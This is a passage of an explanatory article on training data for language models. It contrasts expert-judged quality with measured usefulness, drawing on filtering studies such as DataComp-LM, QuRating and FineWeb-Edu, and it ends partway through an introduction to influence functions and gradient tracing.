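# Why the data a model learns most from is not always what experts call high quality

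## What do "high quality" and "useful" mean for training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from training data, which consists of a very large body of text and smaller collections of example answers and of judgments about which answers are better. Developers have to choose all of this data. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) count about 250 billion pages in Common Crawl, the web archive from which many developers start. Developers commonly aim to discard most of such a pool and keep what looks good.

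Text usually looks high quality when it seems accurate, well written, and made or approved by someone who knows the subject. Developers can also rank data by how useful it is, by training models on different selections and measuring the results. The two rankings sometimes agree. When they differ, a developer who trusts appearances will put effort into data the model learns little from, or throw away data it would have learned a lot from.

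### From text to a trained model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which can be bytes, characters, parts of words or longer pieces. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next one. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Over a text of $T$ tokens the average is

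$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, states the same aim the other way up, as making the log-probabilities as large as possible. A saved copy of the parameters part of the way through is a checkpoint. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, style or authorship. A spam page and a court judgment both enter it as sequences of tokens.

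In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of web text, code, books and papers. Midtraining continues with the same objective on a smaller, chosen set of documents. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically more specialised than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses, or demonstrations. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like the marked ones. Sometimes it does this through a reward model, which learns from the pairs to score responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own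 attempts, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open family of models that went through the stages in this order, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. Other models use a different order. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) also started with pretraining, on 15.1 trillion tokens, and midtraining, on about 1.9 trillion. The team then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models into one, and used supervised fine-tuning last to repair the remaining gaps. The same demonstration would therefore enter training at quite different points in the two recipes.

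### What experts call quality

In *What Makes a High-Quality Training Dataset for Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 219 practitioners in 23 countries to rate 18 characteristics of a good dataset on a scale up to 5. Reliable sources scored highest (4.71), followed by relevance to the task (4.70) and accuracy (4.65), which covers correct labels as well as correct facts. Richness in knowledge scored 4.26; the questionnaire's example was that Wikipedia has more of it than social media. The absence of content such as spam, machine-generated pages and ungrammatical pages scored 4.19.

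For pretraining text, "high quality" often has a narrower meaning. Albalak and colleagues say the term has no clear definition there, and they adopt its common meaning of human-written text that has probably been edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles.

Beyond these criteria, judgments of quality also depend on taste. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten people at Google who work with such data. All ten put quality first, but they did not agree on what it was. They all judged it by scanning examples in a spreadsheet, and one described reading the first ten and then maybe some in the middle. Another said that curating high-quality data means going through each item by hand "as an expert", which does not scale to thousands of examples. The sample was small and from a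 single company, and tools have changed since, but *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) still reports no consensus definition.

Judged quality is how good a piece of data looks to a human expert, or to a classifier or model standing in for one. The notion is loose, but accuracy, correct labels, polish and expert authorship are all properties of the item alone. An editor can correct a page's grammar, trace its facts and look up its author without knowing which model will train on it or what else that model has already seen. Several entries on the practitioners' list are not properties of a single item. Relevance depends on the task, and diversity, balance, size, a wide range of sources and the absence of duplicates are properties of a whole collection, but none of these takes the state of the model into account.

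Some respondents in the survey by Yu and colleagues wanted to keep a portion of badly written text, arguing that users write badly too and a model trained on clean prose may struggle with their questions. This argument is about the text's effect on the model, so inspecting the text can't settle it. Wu defines quality as freedom from noise, errors and formatting faults, and value as a sample's marginal contribution to the model's performance. Wu makes a similar distinction about difficulty, between the number of reasoning steps in a solution, which is fixed, and how hard the solution is to learn, which depends on the model.

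### Usefulness as a difference between two models

The usefulness of a piece of training data is the change in a chosen measure of the trained model that results from adding, removing or reweighting that data. For example, a document's usefulness is the difference in that measure between a model trained with the document and one trained without it, with everything else kept the same. The target is the task, behaviour or test behind the measure. A page of chess openings might be useful for one target and worthless for another, so calling data "useful" is incomplete without naming the target.

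Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, give the definition a compact form:

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

This is the change in the measure $f$ that results from the data change $a$, given the current checkpoint $\theta_t$, the mixture $w$ of the other training data, and the remaining budget $B_t$. It compares two runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same budget on the same mixture, except that only one includes $a$. The result is the final value of $f$ in the run with $a$ minus the final value in the run without it, so an improvement is negative if $f$ is a loss and positive if it is a test score. The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but other people's experiments show that changing the checkpoint, the mixture, or the budget can each reverse a ranking.

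A training example's usefulness can depend on the checkpoint, the point in training at which it is measured. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to match objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine with their features. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. In the earlier phase, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network was separating mammals from birds, the dog example hindered that learning. The researchers also retrained the network without the dog, tracked the loss on the other objects over time, and found the same pattern. In this toy setting, they could derive the effect mathematically as well as observe it.

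The mixture matters because each document in a training set takes the place of another. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only on web text with models trained on two thirds web text and one third sources with a good reputation (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, the question site Stack Exchange and code from GitHub). It made this comparison for four web collections, using each model's average score on a set of benchmark tasks.

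| Web collection | Web text alone | With a third from reputable sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama, web part | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The Wikipedia articles were no worse in the last row than in the first, but they displaced better data. The team admits that it could not properly study variation between runs, so a single difference of 1.2 points deserves some caution. The steady decline down the column is more convincing than any one entry.

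The training budget affects which data is more useful. Matlin and colleagues point to several experiments, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, in which unfiltered text overtook filtered text once repetition had exhausted the filtered pool. To see why this is plausible, suppose a filter keeps 100 billion tokens out of a trillion. Training on 100 billion tokens uses each filtered page once. Training on two trillion tokens uses each filtered page twenty times, or each page in the unfiltered pool twice. A model learns little from even an excellent page the twentieth time, and may well learn more from a mediocre page it has never seen.

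The data change $a$ needs the same care, because "how much does this document matter?" has at least three meanings.

| Action | Quantity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing document $z$ | $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$ | a model trained without $z$ against one trained with it |
| Reweighting $z$ | $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ | the effect of a very small increase in the weight of $z$, from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$ |
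| Replacing mixture $w$ with $w'$ | $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$ | a model trained on one blend of data against one trained on another |

Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one action should not be applied to another. If forty pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks worthless, but removing all forty eliminates the fact. A reweighting estimate measures the rate of change at the present weight, and that rate may change long before the weight reaches zero or doubles. The effect of replacing data depends as much on what is added as on what is removed.

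They also retell a case from Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced a small model's toxic output back to its training data and ranked all the training documents by how much they seemed to contribute. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the training set cut toxicity by a tenth at most. Removing the top half cut it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Keeping the documents and penalising small clusters of tokens inside them during training cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten, which showed that the tracing was informative even though deleting documents was the wrong way to use it.

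Removing a document also measures what it has already contributed, whereas a developer in the middle of a training run wants to know what it would contribute next. A document that helped the model form an ability may not improve that ability any further.

An invented example compares judged quality with usefulness, measured by a model's loss on a set of word problems about compound interest. One document is a precise, carefully edited encyclopaedia entry by an economist. The other is a forum thread full of misspellings, in which somebody works through three calculations line by line and catches a mistake.

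| Document | Expert's score out of 10 | Change in loss, early checkpoint | Change in loss, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entry | 9 | −0.030 | −0.004 |
| Forum thread | 3 | −0.008 | −0.019 |

Suppose the loss at the early checkpoint is 3.200, and the model has not yet connected "principal", "rate" and "term". The entry explains the connection in clean sentences, and training on it lowers the loss to 3.170. The thread uses those words without explaining them and lowers the loss only to 3.192. By the late checkpoint, the loss is 1.900 and the model has learned the vocabulary from hundreds of other pages. It still doesn't consistently carry a calculation through, so the thread now lowers the loss to 1.881 and the entry only to 1.896. The expert's scores are the same at both checkpoints, and they are right about the writing. With a real model, the effect of one document would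 be far smaller and would be lost in the random variation between runs, so researchers estimate it by indirect methods such as influence and datamodels.

### Rater, imitator, training run

A claim that some data is "good" can come from a human rater who has read it, a classifier or model that imitates such a rater, or a measurement on a model trained on the data. People often report one of these as if it were another.

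Developers use automated filters to imitate human judgements of quality because nobody can read billions of pages. In the usual method, as Albalak and colleagues describe it, developers train a small classifier to distinguish a trusted reference set, such as Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered web text. The classifier then scores each page by its resemblance to the reference set. Other developers check how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page, or ask a large language model to rate it. These filters can also introduce preferences that nobody intended. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a filter of this kind to high-school newspapers and found that it favoured articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas.

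Albalak and colleagues use "utility function" for any score that a selection method gives to an item, even a check on its length or the likelihood that it comes from Wikipedia. They use a separate term, "objective function", for the performance of the trained model. The word "utility" can mislead here, because a page can have high utility in this sense before anyone has evidence that it is useful.

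Li and colleagues compared all three on the same pool of web text. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors marked 499 documents as good or bad, and three people rated each document. Their instructions were to judge how useful a document would be for training a language model, and included a link to a list of the tests that would be used to evaluate the model. The raters were therefore trying to predict usefulness rather than just grade prose. In the sample answers, a recipe for five-spice noodles was good and the contact page of a telephone prayer line was bad. On average, the raters agreed with each other 71% of the time.

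The team then measured how well various automatic filters matched the human labels, and how well models of about a billion parameters performed after training on what each filter kept. The filter that matched best asks a language model whether a document would be helpful. It scored a page the humans had called good above one they had called bad about 82% of the time, and the resulting model scored about 28.5 on the benchmark average. Several simple word-based classifiers produced models that scored above 31. Among classifiers of that type, those that produced the best and worst models matched the humans equally well, at about 73%. On individual tests, the relation was weak and inconsistent. Closer agreement with the raters went with slightly better results on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning, and worse results on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension.

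The evidence comes from one pool of text, about 500 labels and small models. The filter closest to human judgment still helped, scoring 28.6 in the main comparison against 27.5 for the same pool without such a filter, but it gained less than filters that the raters agreed with less often. The team guesses that people who pick documents one at a time end up with a collection that lacks diversity, which no single document would reveal, but they did not test this.

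## Does choosing web text for its quality produce better models?

Before developers had much evidence about which web pages help a model, they kept the ones that looked like books and Wikipedia. The best-known case is OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. To train it, Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) filtered Common Crawl with a classifier whose reference set was Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

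The classifier gave each page a score $s$ between 0 and 1. For each page, the team drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly yields small values and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than $1-s$. With their settings, the chance of keeping a page was $(2-s)^{-9}$. A page with a score of 1 was always kept, a page with 0.9 was kept 42% of the time, and a page with 0.5 less than 3% of the time. Even a page with a score of 0 had about one chance in 500 of being kept, because the team wanted to include some text unlike the reference set. They found that this filtering improved the loss on several other kinds of text.

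When Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), their classifier sorted about 92% of new text correctly. But a classifier that can tell Wikipedia from the rest of the web can't necessarily find the pages a model will learn most from. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested a similar filter at several strengths on models with 1.3 billion parameters and found that aggressive filtering could hurt performance. A shortage of text can't explain this, because every training set came to 40 gigabytes, with stricter filters using more raw pages to reach that size. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people optimise for it.

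### Four kinds of quality, tested separately

Resemblance to Wikipedia is a crude stand-in for quality. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to capture more directly what people mean when they call a text good. They showed pairs of texts to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked which had the more polished and beautiful writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise to understand. On pairs with an obvious answer, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers 92% of the time on facts and trivia and more than 97% of the time on the other three questions.

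From 250,000 such comparisons per criterion, the team trained a smaller model to give every text a rating $s$. The ratings had to fit the formula

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

so if text B is rated one point above text A, the judge should prefer B about 73% of the time. The team then rated a corpus of 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion of them in various ways, and trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

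They used the ratings to select documents in two ways. One was to take only the top-rated documents. The other was to draw documents at random, with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, so that poorly rated documents were still included, but less often. Here $s$ is a document's rating, and a larger "temperature" $\tau$ makes the ratings matter less. At $\tau = 2$, the highest temperature they tried, a document rated two standard deviations above average was about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

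The table gives each model's perplexity on ordinary text from the same corpus and its average score on ten tasks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 represents roughly the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely tokens.

| How the team chose the text | Perplexity | Task average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Writing style, top-rated only | 10.53 | 43.4 |
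| Writing style, sampled | 8.90 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia, top-rated only | 10.56 | 45.8 |
| Facts and trivia, sampled | 8.91 | 46.2 |
| Educational value, top-rated only | 10.59 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, sampled | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise, top-rated only | 11.54 | 43.9 |
| Required expertise, sampled | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 10.67 | 42.9 |
| At random, with 50% more text | 8.46 | 46.8 |

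Selecting only the top-rated documents made perplexity worse under all four criteria. The top-rated documents for facts and educational value produced models that did better on tasks than those trained on random text, while the top-rated documents for writing style and required expertise produced models that did worse. Required expertise is probably the criterion closest to what a specialist would look for, and its top-rated documents gave the worst perplexity of the four.

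Sampling helped because it kept the selection varied. For educational value, taking the top-rated documents and sampling by rating gave the same average across tasks. The top-rated documents raised reading comprehension by 3.8 points but lowered world knowledge by half a point. The sampled documents improved results on all ten tasks, and the resulting model nearly matched one trained on random text for 50% longer. Sampling by writing style matched or beat every other selection of that size on perplexity, but it added only a tenth of a point on the tasks. Ranking these datasets by loss on ordinary text would therefore have put them in the wrong order for task performance.

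Wettig and colleagues also trained models on the lowest-rated documents. None of these selections meaningfully improved the overall average. But selecting documents with few facts, or documents that required little expertise, improved scores on all three tests of everyday common sense, such as predicting how an ordinary scene continues. Pages that a specialist would call trivial can still describe everyday activities, such as making breakfast.

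These experiments were small. Others had already cleaned and deduplicated the corpus, so random selection was a stronger baseline than it would have been on raw web pages. The ratings were also flawed, since some documents scored high for educational value because they were about schools or universities, even though they taught nothing.

### Choosing what good text looks like

In the table above, selecting text that resembles Wikipedia scored two points below random selection. *DataComp-LM* tested the same idea on a larger scale. The team trained several classifiers with different reference sets, used each one to pick the top tenth of the same web pool, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The first score below is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. The second is accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school and university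 subjects, where guessing gives 25.

| Examples of good text | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHermes is a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI models. ExplainLikeImFive is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the team used its high-scoring posts. Few editors would rank either above an encyclopaedia, but filtering with them scored 3.5 points higher than the GPT-3 recipe in the second row. A model trained on RefinedWeb, a public dataset of web text cleaned with simple rules and no such classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. Comparing this score with the GPT-3 recipe's is approximate, because the team filtered its own reproduction of RefinedWeb,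 but it suggests that selecting text for its resemblance to Wikipedia was no better than using no classifier.

Other signs of human approval did no better. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most, as a search engine might, lowered a smaller model's score from 27.5 to 26.1. The team also retried the reputable sources that had lowered the score when mixed into its best dataset, this time adding only the parts that its own classifier rated highest. The score still fell slightly, from 31.7 without them to between 30.0 and 31.5, depending on the source.

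Forum posts and AI-written answers may have made such good examples because they consist of questions and answers, and the tests are mostly questions. The gain doesn't come from the classifier finding web pages that contained the test questions. When the team deleted passages that overlapped with two of the tests and trained again, the score on MMLU rose from 51.8 to 52.7, and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 77.9 to 78.4. A more general match in subject and form might still explain the gain.

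Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, defined quality differently when they filtered FineWeb, their web dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They told it to focus on knowledge at primary and middle school level, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. To save compute, they then trained a classifier to imitate those scores, and kept every page with a score of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu.

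Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of the full FineWeb raised the MMLU score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33% to 37%. Its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. The averages across all the tests differed by only about 2%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting broad web text and forums such as Reddit. The team set the filter's threshold at 3 because that gave the best trade-off between tests of knowledge and tests like HellaSwag. The filter kept more pages on teaching and history, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel.

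FineWeb-Edu and the best dataset in *DataComp-LM* both count as high quality, but they help with different things. In *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a small open model, training on FineWeb-Edu led to higher scores on MMLU, ARC and another test of school science, while the *DataComp-LM* data led to higher scores on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning. The developers settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% *DataComp-LM* data. These results suggest that "quality" is not a single property that each filter measures more or less accurately, because one dataset should then have been better on every test.

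Penedo and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from measured results to rules for recognising good pages. They had removed duplicates across many years of web pages, which eliminated about 90% of the text in one snapshot from 2013. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the text they had kept, which contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. The team compared more than 50 simple statistics between a better and a worse version of the snapshot, derived 16 possible rules, and tested each by training a model. They kept three, one of which discards pages where no more than 12% of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. An editor would have thrown out most of the same pages, so for the worst pages, judged quality and usefulness for training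 largely agree.

### What a quality classifier ranks highest

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual explanation of these classifiers is wrong. Developers usually say that the reference set is ideal but too small, and that the classifier finds more text like it. The paper's argument starts from how a classifier's score works.

Write $p_{HQ}(x)$ for how common a document $x$ is in the high-quality reference set, and $p_{LQ}(x)$ for how common it is on the web in general. The classifier sees equal numbers of documents from both and estimates the chance that a given one came from the reference set. If it does this as well as possible, its score is

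$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+1}, \qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

The score rises whenever the ratio $r$ rises, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by $r$. A page can have a high $r$ because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

Take two invented documents, a clear magazine article and a worked chemistry exercise.

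| Document | Frequency in reference set | Frequency on the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine article | 6 per million | 4 per million | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry exercise | 2 per million | 0.2 per million | 10 | 0.91 |

The article is three times as typical of the reference set as the exercise, but the exercise ranks well above it because the web contains so few exercises. A filter with a cut-off at 0.8 keeps the exercise and discards the article, even though reproducing the reference set would take three articles for every exercise.

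If the developer tightens the filter gradually, the first cuts remove spam. Spam is common on the web and almost absent from the reference set, so the remaining text becomes more similar to the reference set. Later cuts remove pages like the magazine article, which makes the remaining text less similar again. As the filter tightens, models trained on the remaining text should therefore first get better at predicting the reference set, and then worse.

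Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern with models of 350 million parameters. They filtered one large web collection using several different reference sets and varied how much they kept, from all of it to a small top fraction, always leaving enough text that no model had to repeat any. They measured accuracy on the easier half of ARC and loss on the reference set. As the filter became stricter, accuracy generally rose. Loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose, except when the reference set was made up of ARC questions, in which case it kept falling. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

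Information theory gives the loss a more exact meaning here. If a model has learned the distribution of its filtered training data perfectly, its loss on the reference set is

$$H(D_{HQ}) + \mathrm{KL}(D_{HQ}\,\|\,D_{\text{filtered}})$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the reference set is, and no filter can change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the filtered data are from the reference set. So when the loss rises, the filtered data must have moved further from the reference set. The formula is only a guide, because no small model learns its data perfectly, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

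To find what the strict filters were still matching, the team divided one reference set, a collection of knowledge-heavy web documents called KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set as well as the web, and the documents it scored highest were also the closest to the ARC questions. Further training on that top tenth improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC score, but training on the same number of tokens from all of KnowledgePile did not.

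Unlike the filter, importance sampling is designed to reproduce the reference set, by resampling web pages until the mixture matches. With a reference set of AI-written answers, it produced models that predicted those answers better than the filter's models did but scored lower on ARC. When ARC was the reference set, importance sampling did better on ARC as well. Imitating a reference set therefore works well when that set is the target, but poorly when someone chose it only because it looked good.

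The paper claims that filtered web text can produce better models than the high-quality set itself, even when that set is large. No curated collection was large enough to test this, so the team made one by taking the top 20% of the web according to a first classifier. They used that as the reference set for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. The model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, and the model trained on the larger set scored 50.1%. The experiment therefore only compared strict filtering with looser filtering of the same web pages. It did not include a model trained on a trillion tokens of expert-written text.

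### A scale that does run from dirty to clean

Because these classifiers may not measure quality, Nait Saada and colleagues propose a different test. A model normally predicts messy text best after training on messy text of the same kind, and a perfect learner always would. If a model trained on other text predicts the messy text better, the other text must have been easier to learn from. The researchers call such text better "data-conditioned". A developer with enough of it would have no reason to train on the messy text at all.

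To see whether this ever happens, the researchers built a series of datasets from ordinary web documents, randomly shuffling the tokens in a larger share of the documents each time. They then trained a model on each dataset and tested it on all the others. A model trained on a cleaner dataset usually predicted a dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one did. The exception was the model trained on no shuffled text at all, which had not learned to predict it. The datasets ranked in much the same order for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so researchers can use a small trial to predict the result for a larger model.

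When the team sorted real web pages into bands by classifier score and ran the same test, no such ordering appeared. A model trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%, and it predicted the bottom 30% better than a model trained on that bottom 30%. The researchers suggest this may be because the middle band is more diverse. They conclude that the classifier's scores reflect style and subject more than how clean a text is.

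Their advice is to use a small trusted collection to remove bad pages, not to carve out a tiny "golden" set. That fits the evidence about spam and broken formatting, but it doesn't quite explain why the most successful filters are so strict. The pool in *DataComp-LM* had already been filtered for spam, and the score still rose from 38.7 to 41.0 when the team narrowed its selection from the top 20% of pages to the top 10%. The pages dropped in that step are hard to describe as noise. At least part of the gain seems to come from selecting subjects and formats that match the tests.

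### What the gains are evidence for

Filtering still saves a large amount of training data and computing power. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the best *DataComp-LM* data scored 51% on MMLU. After 2.6 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics added, the score was 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 model, which used 6.6 times as much computing power. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu reached an MMLU score that took about 300 billion tokens with the next best open dataset. Developers now use classifiers of this kind as a standard step in preparing web text.

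The results also seem to hold for larger models, at least within the range tested. In *DataComp-LM*, the ranking of ten datasets with models of 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with the ranking at 7 billion, and the correlation was higher for sizes in between. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) presents the main challenge to these results. It found that models trained on unfiltered web text overtook those trained on the output of five standard filters when data was scarce but computing power was plentiful.

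There is much more evidence that filtering works than that it works because it finds what experts would call good. The filter that agreed best with human raters in *DataComp-LM* did not produce the best model, and an encyclopaedia made a worse reference set than a forum. Classifiers also pick up features that no expert would defend. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier had learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality, because the documents in their reference set were shorter than ordinary web pages. Selecting different reference documents didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only once the ordinary pages in the training data were equally short.

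The best evidence that expert judgment helps comes from specialised text. In *CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025), human experts chose the better item in about 30 pairs each of computer code, mathematical text and text involving logic. One AI model proposed criteria that might explain the choices, others applied them, and the system kept or revised each criterion according to how often it agreed with the experts. A scoring model trained on the result matched human judgment on 90% of new pairs on which three annotators had agreed. A 3-billion-parameter model trained further on text selected with this scorer did better on code, mathematics and logic tasks than one trained further on randomly chosen text.

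Guo and colleagues also checked the four criteria from *QuRating* against their human judges. Ratings for educational value matched the judges most often (79% on average), followed by required expertise (72%), facts and trivia (68%) and writing style (62%). In the earlier experiments, selecting for educational value had also produced the best model, and selecting for writing style the weakest, so the two sets of results roughly match. However, this comparison covers only four criteria, and the judges were looking at a different kind of text. Still, it seems plausible that experts are better at choosing training text in code and mathematics, where they can check whether something is right, than from the general web, where they have to guess what a recipe or a travel page might teach a model.

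Recent work on other languages shows that choosing web text with a classifier can improve models even without much understanding of why it helps. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of web text in several languages. For Chinese, average accuracy was 40.2% without a classifier, 41.9% with a classifier trained on Chinese examples, and 42.4% with one trained on many languages. For Spanish, the figures were 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.6%, in the same order. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic even selected better French text than one trained on French.

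The researchers started from the idea that good text shares features across languages, such as coherent grammar and dense information. Their results fit that idea, but they admit that the classifier might instead be detecting formatting common to its examples of good text, such as the layout of Wikipedia pages or of questions and answers. Those examples also included exam questions from MMLU and a similar multilingual test, and the benchmarks included versions of both. The models also improved on unrelated tests, including one on whether a sentence follows from another, so this overlap probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. To find out what a particular page contributes, researchers have to measure its effect on the model more directly than by comparing whole filtered datasets.

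## How can the usefulness of a training example be measured?

The most direct way to measure what a passage contributes is to train one model with it and another without it, and compare them. Testing each of the 365 million passages in C4 this way would take 365 million extra training runs. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on the same data produce slightly different models when the random starting point changes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that leaving out one example at a time can miss effects that only a group of examples has. Searching for the best collection is even less practical, because the number of possible collections grows so quickly. There are six ways to choose two passages from four, and about 138 billion ways to choose twenty from forty.

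Researchers therefore estimate a document's effect, usually from gradients. The gradient of a loss contains one number for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so a document's gradient shows how training on it would change the model.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to machine learning. Instead of removing a document, they consider a very small change in its weight. If a document $z$ counts for slightly more than the others, by an amount $\varepsilon$, training looks for the parameters

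$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the pushes from all $N$ documents cancel out at the minimum. Extra weight on $z$ upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the rest of the data push back equally hard. The influence of $z$ on a measure $f$ is the resulting rate of change:

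$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

The factor on the right is the document's gradient. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that measure how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse converts the document's gradient into a movement of the parameters. Parameters move only a little if changing them would sharply raise the loss on the other data, and much further if it would not. The gradient of $f$ then converts that movement into a change in the target. Multiplying the result by $1/N$ approximates the effect of adding one more copy of $z$, and multiplying by $-1/N$ approximates the effect of removing one.

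The curvature can change whether a document looks helpful or harmful. In an invented example, a model has two parameters and $f$ is its loss on a target question.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the target | 3 | −1 | |
| Gradient of the document | 1 | 1 | |
| Product of the two | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Curvature | 6 | 0.5 | |
| Product divided by curvature | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

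With the formula's minus sign, the last sum gives an influence of +1.5, so giving the document more weight would raise the target loss. Without the curvature, the sum of 2 would have made the document look helpful. The document pushes both parameters equally hard, but the other data keep the first from moving much, and the change in the second raises the target loss.

For a model with a billion parameters, the full Hessian has a billion billion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters by treating the layers as independent and counting only some of the parameters in each. Even so, ranking a whole pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much computing as pretraining itself, so studies of large models usually search a sample and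 handle many questions in one pass.

### Gradient tracing

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run itself. In plain gradient descent, one step on document $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. The loss on a target example $z'$ therefore changes by roughly

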